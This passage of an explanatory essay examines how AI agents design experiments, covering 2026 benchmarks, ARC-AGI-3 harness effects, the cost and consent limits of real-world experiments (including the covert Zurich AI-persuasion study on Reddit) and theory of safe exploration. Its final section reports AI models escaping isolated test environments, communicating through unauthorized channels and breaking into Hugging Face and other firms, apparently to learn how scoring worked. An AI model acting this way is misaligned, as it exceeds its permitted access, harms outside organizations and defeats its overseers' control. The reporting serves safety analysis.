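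A simulation can replace an experiment when people already know the relevant laws and can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Engineers can compute a spacecraft's path to Mars without launching test probes first, because they know how gravity works and where the planets are. Meteorologists also understand the physics of air very well, but small errors in their measurements grow so quickly that detailed forecasts fail after about two weeks. In a human body, many of the relevant reactions and quantities are unknown, so a simulated drug trial would depend on a lot of guesses.

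In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kelly argues that simulations can run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and that testing them takes as long as the real process does. The omissions are a problem only if they affect the answer. A simulation of a spacecraft's path, for example, can safely omit the craters on Mars. Comparing a simulation with real measurements can show whether its omissions affect the answer, but only for conditions similar to those tested.

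Developers can prepare for errors in a simulation without knowing what they are. When they train a robot to walk in simulation, they often vary its weight and the friction of the floor at random, so that it learns to cope with a range of conditions. This fails if the real floor has a property that none of the simulated floors had, such as being soft.

In most engineering, simulation reduces the number of experiments but doesn't replace them all. A shipyard looking for the hull with the least drag might simulate 1,024 shapes and build models of the best four to test in a water tank. If the best hull is among those four, the simulation has supplied 8 of the 10 bits needed to find it. The tank tests show which of the four has the least drag and check the simulation. If the measured drag is far from the predicted drag for all four, the best hull may well be one of the 1,020 that the shipyard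 didn't test.

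## How well current AI systems choose their experiments

The shipyard's engineers decide which four hulls to build and test. An AI agent running the same project would have to choose the hulls itself, and each poor choice would waste a test. In 2026, several research groups measured how well language models choose experiments. They put agents into simulated worlds whose rules the researchers knew, which let the researchers check each experiment as well as the final answer.

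### Paying for evidence about causes

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates the trials a website runs when it shows different versions of a page to different users. An agent sees a list of variables and an outcome, and has to find out which variables affect the outcome directly and by how much. The variables' names are random strings, so the agent can't rely on anything it has read about them.

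The agent has a fixed budget for observations and experiments. Observations show a sample of cases as they are. Experiments use more of the budget per case. In an experiment, the agent picks one or more variables, sets each to one value in half of the sample and another value in the other half, and sees how the other variables respond.

To isolate a direct effect, the agent should change one variable and hold the others fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment. If it lets the others respond, it measures the total effect, like the grower whose fertiliser also fed the weeds. On the default budget, a standard statistical procedure that ran one controlled experiment per variable found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials, so a lack of money doesn't explain why agents fail on that budget.

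Liu and colleagues tested 13 models in 3,802 attempts. When a model missed a cause or wrongly named one, the researchers checked what evidence it had gathered about that variable. In 94.5% of these errors, the model had answered before it had adequate evidence. Often it had never tested the variable, or had tested it without holding the others fixed.

The 94.5% figure combines results from all the models, and the counting method tends to raise it. A model that never tests a variable has no experimental result to misread, so poor reasoning about results can only show up in models that run the right experiments. The researchers also counted a variable as never tested if the model had judged it from observations alone, even if it had analysed them carefully.

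In a more direct comparison, a single mid-tier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received one experimental data set for every variable, so it had little to do but interpret the data. It named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when the experiments were controlled, but in only 9 of the same 15 when they measured total effects.

Sonnet 4.6 can evidently interpret good evidence. But in six problems it gave a wrong answer based on data relevant to a different question, although it was free to run more experiments in both conditions. These errors were failures of reasoning as much as of experimental design. In another test, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.6 which variables affected which and asked only for the size of each effect. It did not run a controlled experiment in any of its 15 attempts.

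### What made agents experiment properly

An agent given more money did better because it tested more variables, not because it designed better experiments. With 125 times the budget, the share of problems in which it found exactly the right causes rose from 17% to 78%. These figures seem to come from Sonnet 4.6 alone, although Liu and colleagues do not name the model when reporting them. The agent ran no controlled experiments below the highest budget, and ran them in only 15% of attempts at that budget. The share of errors that involved untested variables fell from 90% to zero, while the share that came from uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%, though only 16 errors remained at the highest budget.

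A few basic statistical tools improved the agent's accuracy at least as much as increasing its budget 125-fold, because they let it analyse observations that used little of the budget. This worked partly because the simulation, unlike the fish farm, has no hidden variables.

Two other changes did get agents to run controlled experiments. When the researchers limited how many cases an agent could buy at once, the share of attempts with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, and the share that found exactly the right causes rose from 21% to 64%. Without the limit, the agent had not worked out a sensible sample size. When the researchers instead added a five-step procedure to the prompt, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt and found exactly the right causes 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

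OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found the right causes 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues do not report how many problems it was tested on, but the percentages for the comparison models are all consistent with a set of 15. Two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted scored 60% and 53%, both lower than two of the models that followed the written procedure. Running controlled experiments is therefore not enough to score well.

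A model can also give the right answer without the evidence for it. On 15 problems that six models all attempted, the two weakest settled only 2% and 5% of the possible causes by experiment, but gave exactly the right answer 13% and 33% of the time. Scoring only the answers would overstate how well these models experiment.

### Tests that could refute a guess

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any increasing sequence, so these triples fit it too, and their guess seemed right.

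*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's number task into a word game, since language models have probably read about the original. Suppose a model sees a bat, a seabird and a small primate, and guesses that the hidden rule is "vertebrates" when it is actually "animals". If the model proposes a dog, an eagle and a shark, the answer is yes under both rules, so the test can't show which is right. If it proposes an ant, a crab and a worm, the answer is yes only if the rule is broader than its guess.

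Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule most often, in 75% of games. The best model without extended reasoning found it in 41%. GPT-5.2-Chat predicted that its guess would be confirmed in only 27% of the tests it chose, while most models without extended reasoning chose such tests 66% to 82% of the time. Across all 12 models, those with a larger share of these tests found the rule less often.

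A test is informative when the guess and the actual rule give different answers, whether the example falls inside or outside the guess. Examples outside the guess were often informative here because the researchers chose the starting words so that first guesses would usually be too narrow. If the guess is "animals" and the rule is "vertebrates", proposing an ant, a crab and a worm is still the right test, but the example is now inside the guess.

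Poor hypotheses also contributed to failure. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. A model testing the wrong kind of rule can choose its tests well and still make little progress.

### Comparing agents with algorithms

Ordinary algorithms can also choose experiments, which gives a baseline for judging language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) compares the two on simulated chemical reactions. A catalyst turns one substance into another by one of 20 possible mechanisms, and the agent has five experiments to find out which. In each experiment, it chooses the starting amounts of the two substances and the catalyst. It then receives six noisy measurements taken over time, along with scores from fitting software showing how well each mechanism explains all the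 data so far.

Identifying one of 20 equally likely mechanisms takes 4.3 bits of information, so doing it with five experiments is difficult but possible. Three of ten language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) identified the mechanism more often than both comparison algorithms.

One of the algorithms was Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict which untried conditions will reduce the uncertainty most. Beating it here is a modest achievement, because it had no information about the mechanisms and learned only from how uncertain the answer had been after earlier experiments. Its first two experiments were also preset, so it chose only three. It did worse than the other algorithm, which spread five experiments evenly over the possible conditions without using the results.

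A third method simulated each candidate experiment under all 20 mechanisms and chose the experiment with the highest approximate expected information gain. It identified the correct mechanism more often than any of the language models. This fits the earlier results for systems that add a Bayesian calculation to a language model, although here the calculation relied on a simulator that the language models could not use.

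Kuroki and colleagues also had language models grade the agents' written reasoning. Nearly all the agents correctly reported which mechanisms had the best scores, but they differed much more in whether they used that to design a useful experiment. In one example, two agents had narrowed the candidates to the same four mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little of its starting substance, which would slow it under one mechanism but not under two of the others. The other proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the difference it was trying to test.

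The models that got better grades for experimental design from language-model graders also identified the mechanism more often, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But when two chemists graded a sample of the same reasoning, one agreed with the language models' design grades more closely than the other did. A model can also describe a sensible plan and still choose conditions that reveal little.

Written instructions had less effect here than in the causal problems. When the researchers told nine models to reason in four steps, the models made more specific predictions, but their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. This may be because Liu and colleagues told their agents which comparison to make, while a chemist has to work out a different comparison for each pair of mechanisms.

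### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

These chemistry tests gave agents a complete list of mechanisms, but *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models without one. Its 22 simulated worlds have unusual physics, including gravity that fades abnormally fast with distance, forces that periodically reverse, and invisible particles that pull on visible ones. In each round, the agent places particles, sets their speeds and charges, and chooses when to measure them.

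At the end, the agent explains the law in words and writes it as a program. It passes if the program's prediction error is below 10% and another language model, using a human-written scoring guide, rates the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed 22%. With five attempts at each world, Opus 4.7 passed half of them at least once and GPT-5.5 passed 36%. The best open model passed 4.5% on one attempt and 9% on five. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at their default reasoning settings and might have done better with more compute.

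To measure how much the agents' choices helped, the researchers repeated the test with randomly placed particles. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments than with the random ones, while open models did about equally well with both. Random placement is an easy baseline to beat, as it was for most of the self-driving laboratories, but several of these models did not beat it.

Extra rounds of experiments also helped the two leading models differently. Opus 4.7 kept improving as the limit rose from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus 4.7 with up to 8 rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after 4, even though its predictions became more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants.

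The worlds where even the best agents failed usually had some hidden feature, such as an extra dimension or a third type of particle. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one case, the force changed over time, but the agent had measured at too few moments to notice.

These results are already dated. The 11 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on the causal problems, and none of the studies in this section tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi describes in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model.

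### Evidence that agents ignore

The studies disagree about how well agents use results once they have them. According to Wiemann and colleagues, a 2026 study by Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues found that AI agents reasoning in eight scientific domains ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief because a result had refuted it in only 26%. The agents reasoned this way even when their final answers were correct.

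By contrast, Kuroki and colleagues found that nearly all their agents updated their beliefs correctly. The difference may come from how the agents received the evidence. The software in that study turned the measurements into a score for each mechanism, so the agents had to do little more than read a list of scores to update. Sonnet 4.6 likewise received its controlled results sorted by variable when it solved 14 of 15 causal problems. GPT-4o did much worse at Twenty Questions without a program to keep track of the replies. In a laboratory, an agent will often have to notice by itself that a result contradicts its beliefs.

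The studies also differ on whether all models share these failures. According to Kuroki and colleagues, Ríos-García argues that the failures are largely uniform across models. But in the chemistry tests, models varied widely in how they designed experiments, and this variation correlated with their accuracy. Both studies rely on what the models wrote, which may omit evidence that affected their answers.

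### ARC-AGI-3 and the number of actions

Unlike these tests, ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people, by measuring how many actions a player needs to learn an unfamiliar game. It has 135 simple games, each with several levels, on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the goal as well as the rules (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). On each turn, the player presses a key or clicks on a square and sees what changes, so many early moves are experiments.

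Only moves count towards the score, and a model can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level that a model completes, the score is

**(human actions / model's actions)².**

The number of human actions is the median among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of those players is even. If that median is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%. In ARC Prize's example, a model that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%. Squaring increases the penalty for wasted moves, since without it the same model would score 50%.

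Later levels count for more because they require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. Suppose a model matches the human median on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, which earns it 25% for that level, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. A model can score up to 115% on a level if it needs fewer actions than people, which can make up for a weaker level, but it can't score more than 100% for the whole game.

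In 2026, ARC Prize relaxed its human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves, so the old baseline partly reflected luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

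The new baseline is still higher than average human performance because it leaves out people who did not complete the level. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco and says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. On the 25 public games, participants completed all levels in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The change of baseline was far too small to explain the rise.

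Training on similar games could explain part of it. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, because one model used their colour code when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. To make this harder, ARC Prize designed the private games to have little in common with the public ones. But any new game would still be less novel to a model that had practised on thousands of other puzzle games.

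### The same model with a better memory

On the same day, ARC Prize reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and sends back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

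| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. In the Standard harness, its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each move. An experiment helps a learner only if the learner retains the conclusion, and a model that loses its reasoning has to rely on its notes or work out the conclusion again.

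In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol used the same two settings, preserved reasoning and condensed records. With them, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is therefore the better measure of progress between models. The 99.9% score is arguably more relevant for comparing models with people, since people remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

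In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It now says this is still true of brute-force methods, but that a frontier model generally acts about as efficiently as people once it understands the rules. On this account, low scores come mainly from games whose rules the model never works out.

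Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games, including one that compared its predictions with what it observed.

The lower action count doesn't by itself show that Astra learns from fewer experiments than people. The score counts both the actions a player uses to discover the rules and those used to reach the goal. If a level takes at least 12 actions and a person uses 30, the extra 18 went to exploring or to a poor route. A model could explore as much as that person and still use fewer actions by planning a better route. To separate learning from planning, an evaluator would have to count the actions each player took before being able to predict the game correctly.

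### From simulations to laboratories

Astra did very well in two quite different tests, which is some evidence of a general skill at learning by experiment. In both tests, however, it chose from a fixed set of actions, saw the results immediately, and did no damage when it made a mistake. Some ARC-AGI-3 games also let players undo a move. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and lack the complexity of the real world.

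When experiments are easy to run, an agent can choose them poorly and still succeed. With 125 times the budget, an agent that hardly ever ran a controlled experiment still solved 78% of the causal problems. In the protein project with GPT-5, a round took about a month, so 125 rounds would take more than ten years. Good choices therefore matter more in a laboratory than in a simulation, and a model that succeeds in a simulation by testing everything may fail in the laboratory.

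These simulations also leave out some of the errors found in real measurements. The physics worlds add random noise of a known kind but, as Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge, their instruments have no systematic faults. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high would raise Duhem's problem, because the agent would have to test the instrument as well as the theory.

Random noise alone made explanations worse in some worlds. In one with two particles, their quality collapsed once the noise exceeded 20% of the variation in the data. In a world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise, after designing experiments to reduce the noise's effect.

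In other respects, the simulations may be harder than laboratory work. Liu and colleagues removed every clue from the variables' names, while an agent working in chemistry would know a great deal about the substances it was testing. That knowledge lowers B and can suggest which experiment to run, but it can also mislead an agent in domains that break familiar rules, as the invented physics worlds do.

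Kuroki and colleagues say their benchmark does not directly assess whether agents are ready for laboratory work. A direct test would give the same robots, budget and deadline to a language model, a conventional algorithm and a group of experts, and count the experiments each needed to reach a confirmed answer.

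## What real-world experiments cost and the harm they can do

An agent that makes a bad move in ARC-AGI-3 loses a few points. In a laboratory or a hospital, a bad experiment can use up a year's budget or injure someone, and the agent may need permission before it can try anything. Expense and the need for permission lower r, and they can prevent the agent from running the most informative experiment.

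### Money, equipment and permission

When a learner has a fixed budget, the price of an experiment limits how many it can run. A hundred million dollars would pay for 5 million of the barley company's $20 trays, or for 1,000 protein structures at the commonly estimated $100,000 each. It would pay for only about five large drug trials. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated that the trials behind new drugs approved by US regulators in 2015 and 2016 had a median cost of $19 million. Each trial yields at most one bit about whether a drug works, so $100 million would buy at most about five bits on that question.

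Some equipment is scarce even for labs that can pay for it. Biologists measure many protein structures at synchrotrons, which are large, very bright X-ray sources. To use one, they usually have to submit a proposal to a committee that makes its selections a few times a year. An AI system could write a proposal in a minute, but it would still have to wait for the next deadline.

Existing data can also be hard to get. Hospital records might answer many medical questions without new experiments, which would lower B. But US privacy law generally requires a hospital to get each patient's permission, obtain a waiver from a review board or remove identifying details before it shares records with researchers. Researchers may need some of the details that are removed, such as exact dates. Companies keep much of their data private for commercial reasons.

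An AI system needs a person or institution to act as the customer when it orders materials. In the protein project with GPT-5, staff bought the chemicals the model suggested. The main US rules apply to the buyer and the material, whether or not software chose the order. In 2024, the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that check both the customer and the ordered sequence for signs of danger. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. At that time, no federal law required suppliers to screen orders from privately funded buyers. The rules are much stricter for a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and anyone who handles them must first pass a federal security check. An AI system can't pass this check, so a person has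 to hold the material and be responsible for it.

### Consent and the Zurich study

Experiments on people normally require their consent, which takes time to get and can change the result. A team at the University of Zurich did not get consent when it tested whether language models could change people's minds in ordinary online arguments. It ran the experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

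From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts without telling the forum. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers at least reviewed the comments before posting them. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. Some accounts had invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one that posed as a survivor of sexual assault and another as a trauma counsellor.

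The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content. Its moderators learned of the study only when the researchers told them afterwards, and said they would have refused permission if asked. Reddit announced formal legal demands against the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning. The researchers later decided not to publish their results.

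There was a scientific reason for secrecy. People who know they are arguing with a machine may respond differently, so telling them could change what the study measures. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to debate either humans or AIs, and told them afterwards which they had met. Such volunteers may care less about the topic than people who post their own opinions, so each debate might reveal less about persuasion on a real forum. Recruiting them also takes time and money. In terms of the limit, requiring consent usually lowers r and sometimes also lowers b.

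The secret study also yielded less information than one would expect from 1,783 comments. When a comment by a supposed trauma counsellor earned a delta, researchers could not tell from the delta whether the argument or the invented experience had persuaded the reader. Because the team withheld its results, other researchers learned little from them.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Reddit could delete the comments and the university could apologize, although neither would fully repair the harm. Other experiments can do harm that cannot be repaired at all. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Most algorithms that learn from continual feedback essentially try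 every behaviour and see what works, which is reasonable only if catastrophe is impossible.

In reinforcement learning, this assumption usually takes the form of ergodicity, which means that the learner can get from any state of its environment to any other. Ergodicity holds in chess, where a program can start a new game after losing, but not in a chemistry lab, where a chemist can die from inhaling a toxic gas.

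*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without ergodicity. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a way of behaving is its average expected future reward, with more weight on the near future. The agent does not know the laws of its environment, which may be any that a computer could simulate. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the value of its behaviour and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero.

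This standard is less demanding than it looks, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. An agent that has fallen into a pit meets the standard if it does as well as it can from inside the pit. Cohen and colleagues prove that even this standard is incompatible with safety.

Suppose the agent controls a factory with a red button. It has pressed the button nine times, always with bad results, and now considers never pressing it again. One of the environments it has to allow for matches everything it has seen so far, but there the tenth press brings maximum rewards forever. If the agent never presses again, it will observe and do the same things in that environment as in the real one, so it will miss those rewards and won't be optimal there. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every environment it has to allow for must therefore press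 a tenth time. The same reasoning applies after the tenth press and every later one.

Cohen and colleagues extend this argument from buttons to every sequence of actions that a program can specify, starting from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. The agent has to carry out each of these sequences infinitely often, a result they call the "Try Everything" lemma.

If one of the sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person or an advanced machine that could no longer harm itself would have lost most of its ability to act. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed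 or incapacitated with probability 1.

According to the theorem, any event, including a laboratory fire or a patient's death, either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. It matters little in practice, because the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far keep trying everything even in environments that violate it.

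The requirement that the guarantee cover every computable environment matters much more, because it means the agent cannot dismiss even the absurd world in which the tenth press of the button brings paradise. An engineer who can rule out such worlds in advance can build an agent that leaves the button alone. The proof also concerns the infinite long run and sets no time by which the fatal attempt must happen, so a machine that runs for a year may never reach it. The proof is therefore a poor guide to how often real AI systems will have accidents. It does show that a learner that starts with no safe assumptions about its world cannot be guaranteed both to end up with the best behaviour and to stay out of danger.

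An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never changes from 0. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59, so a learner that explores only when it expects to gain will try it. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the second action will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first action. The learner never tries the second action again, although there is still a small chance that it would eventually give the higher reward.

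One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not believe he could, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. When the only informative experiment might be fatal, a sensible learner does not run it, so some of B stays missing however much r or b increases.

### Widening a region already known to be safe

A learner that knows at least one safe option can work outwards from it. Suppose a chemist wants to find the highest temperature at which a vessel stays below 10 bar. At 50 °C the pressure is 4 bar, and the chemist knows that it rises by at most 0.2 bar per degree, so the next 30 degrees must be safe. The chemist tests 80 °C and measures 7 bar, which makes another 15 degrees safe. If the pressure rises by 0.1 bar per degree, the limit is 110 °C. Each test then halves the distance to the limit, and the fifth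 gets within 2 degrees.

The less the chemist knows about how fast the pressure can rise, the more tests the chemist needs. If it might rise by as much as 1 bar per degree, the first safe step is only 6 degrees, and getting equally close takes 33 tests. A chemist who ignored the danger could repeatedly halve the range from 50 to 200 °C and finish in seven tests, but the first, at 125 °C, would produce 11.5 bar.

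The SafeOpt algorithm works in a similar way when nobody knows such a simple rule. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of each untested setting and gives a margin of error. SafeOpt counts a setting as safe only if the worst result within that margin is acceptable. It then looks for safe settings that might beat the best result so far or extend the safe region, and tests the one whose result is most uncertain. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses this method to tune the controls of small four-rotor drones.

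Some of the experiments therefore serve only to expand the region known to be safe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes an algorithm that expands this region first and then looks for the best setting. A related method, in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), uses a fixed number of early rounds to try randomly chosen settings inside the region already known to be safe, then starts looking for a better result.

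SafeOpt also can't cross a dangerous gap. If the vessel were unsafe between 110 and 130 °C but safe and more productive at 140 °C, the chemist could never reach 140 °C in small safe steps. And as *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) notes, the algorithm needs a set of safe points to start from.

People can misjudge which starting point is safe. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received the first human doses of the antibody TGN1412. The dose was 1/500 of one that had caused no harm in monkeys, but all six men suffered organ failure, though they survived. Staff had started the infusions only about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone knew how ill the first would become. European regulators later recommended a pause between the first volunteers in such trials, which protects the later volunteers but turns one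 round of six into several rounds.

### Pessimism and asking for help

Another remedy is to have the learner assume the worst about anything it has not tried. Suppose a farm robot can use a familiar pesticide that saves 60% of the crop, or a new one that has a 95% chance of saving 90% and a 5% chance of saving nothing and permanently ruining the soil. The new pesticide would save 85.5% on average in the first year, so a robot that maximizes that year's expected harvest would use it. A pessimistic robot would compare the worst cases, 60% and nothing, and stay with the familiar pesticide.

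Cohen and Hutter make this idea precise in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers just enough of its most probable models of the world to cover a chosen share of its belief, then picks the behaviour with the best worst case across those models. With a share of 90%, the robot would ignore the possibility of ruined soil and use the new pesticide, but with 99% it would consider that possibility and not use it. They show that, under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an unprecedented kind of event, even one its designers never thought of.

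The drawback of pessimism is that the agent may never find out it was wrong. If the new pesticide is harmless, the robot will lose a third of its possible harvest every year because it never runs the test that would show this. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent hand over control to a mentor, who may be more willing to try things.

Cohen and colleagues also used a mentor in their earlier paper. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to let the mentor act instead. Because it has only a finite amount left to learn, it hands over less and less often, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment where mistakes could be permanent, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But it is not guaranteed to find the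 best behaviour, because the mentor may never take the actions that would reveal it.

The mentor also has to be trustworthy at the task, as a pilot is at flying or a surgeon is at surgery. A mentor who only vetoed dangerous actions would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this is better if the mentor can recognize danger as it arises. They doubt that people always can, since people avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are too complicated or unfamiliar to try.

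Plaut and colleagues ask how often an agent needs such help. In their model, each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. Because the chances multiply, an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and the agent can apply an answer to similar situations, the share of steps on which it has to ask can fall towards zero.

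How much asking people first slows learning depends on how often the agent asks and how long they take to answer. Suppose an agent runs one test a minute and waits half an hour for each answer. If it asks before one test in ten, the average test takes four minutes, and r falls to a quarter of what it was. If it asks before one test in 100, the average is 1.3 minutes.

### How many harmless trials show that something is safe

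A developer may want to prove that harm is rare before letting an agent work without supervision. If a trial causes harm with probability p, the chance that n trials in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs a run of harmless trials so long that it would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if p were 1 in 1,000:

**0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.**

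If n trials cause no harm, the upper limit on p, the probability of harm per trial, is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that p is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million harmless trials. A single harmful result would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

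So many trials are necessary because each harmless one is very weak evidence that harm is impossible. A trial is certain to be harmless if harm is impossible, and it is harmless with probability 0.999 if harm occurs once in 1,000 trials. Each harmless result therefore favors the first hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of only 1.001. Shifting the odds by a factor of 20 takes about 3,000 such results, or 57 years at one trial a week.

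The trials are themselves dangerous. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 trials will cause harm three times on average. If the harm would be irreparable, the developer would have to test somewhere safer, such as a simulation or an isolated computer network. But the rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the developer cares about, and results from an isolated network may not apply to the open internet. Strictly speaking, the developer also has to restart the count whenever it retrains the model.

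### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI traces the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and they also communicated through unauthorized channels.

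METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' reasoning and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the attack was an experiment, and ranking experiments only by expected information gain could place it above a harmless test.

Other developers soon disclosed similar cases, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations. Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked a company after a configuration error gave it internet access during a test. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies during a test in May. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has reported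 incidents from runs in which agents had live internet access. Like the Reddit users, these outside organizations had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

Anthropic's review shows how easily a tester could miss such behaviour. If exactly three of the 141,000 runs led to a break-in, the rate was one in 47,000, and a tester who had run 3,000 of them, chosen at random, would have had a 94% chance of seeing no break-in. More than three runs may have led to one, and many of the tests probably gave the model no route to the internet, so the rate in tests that did could have been far higher.

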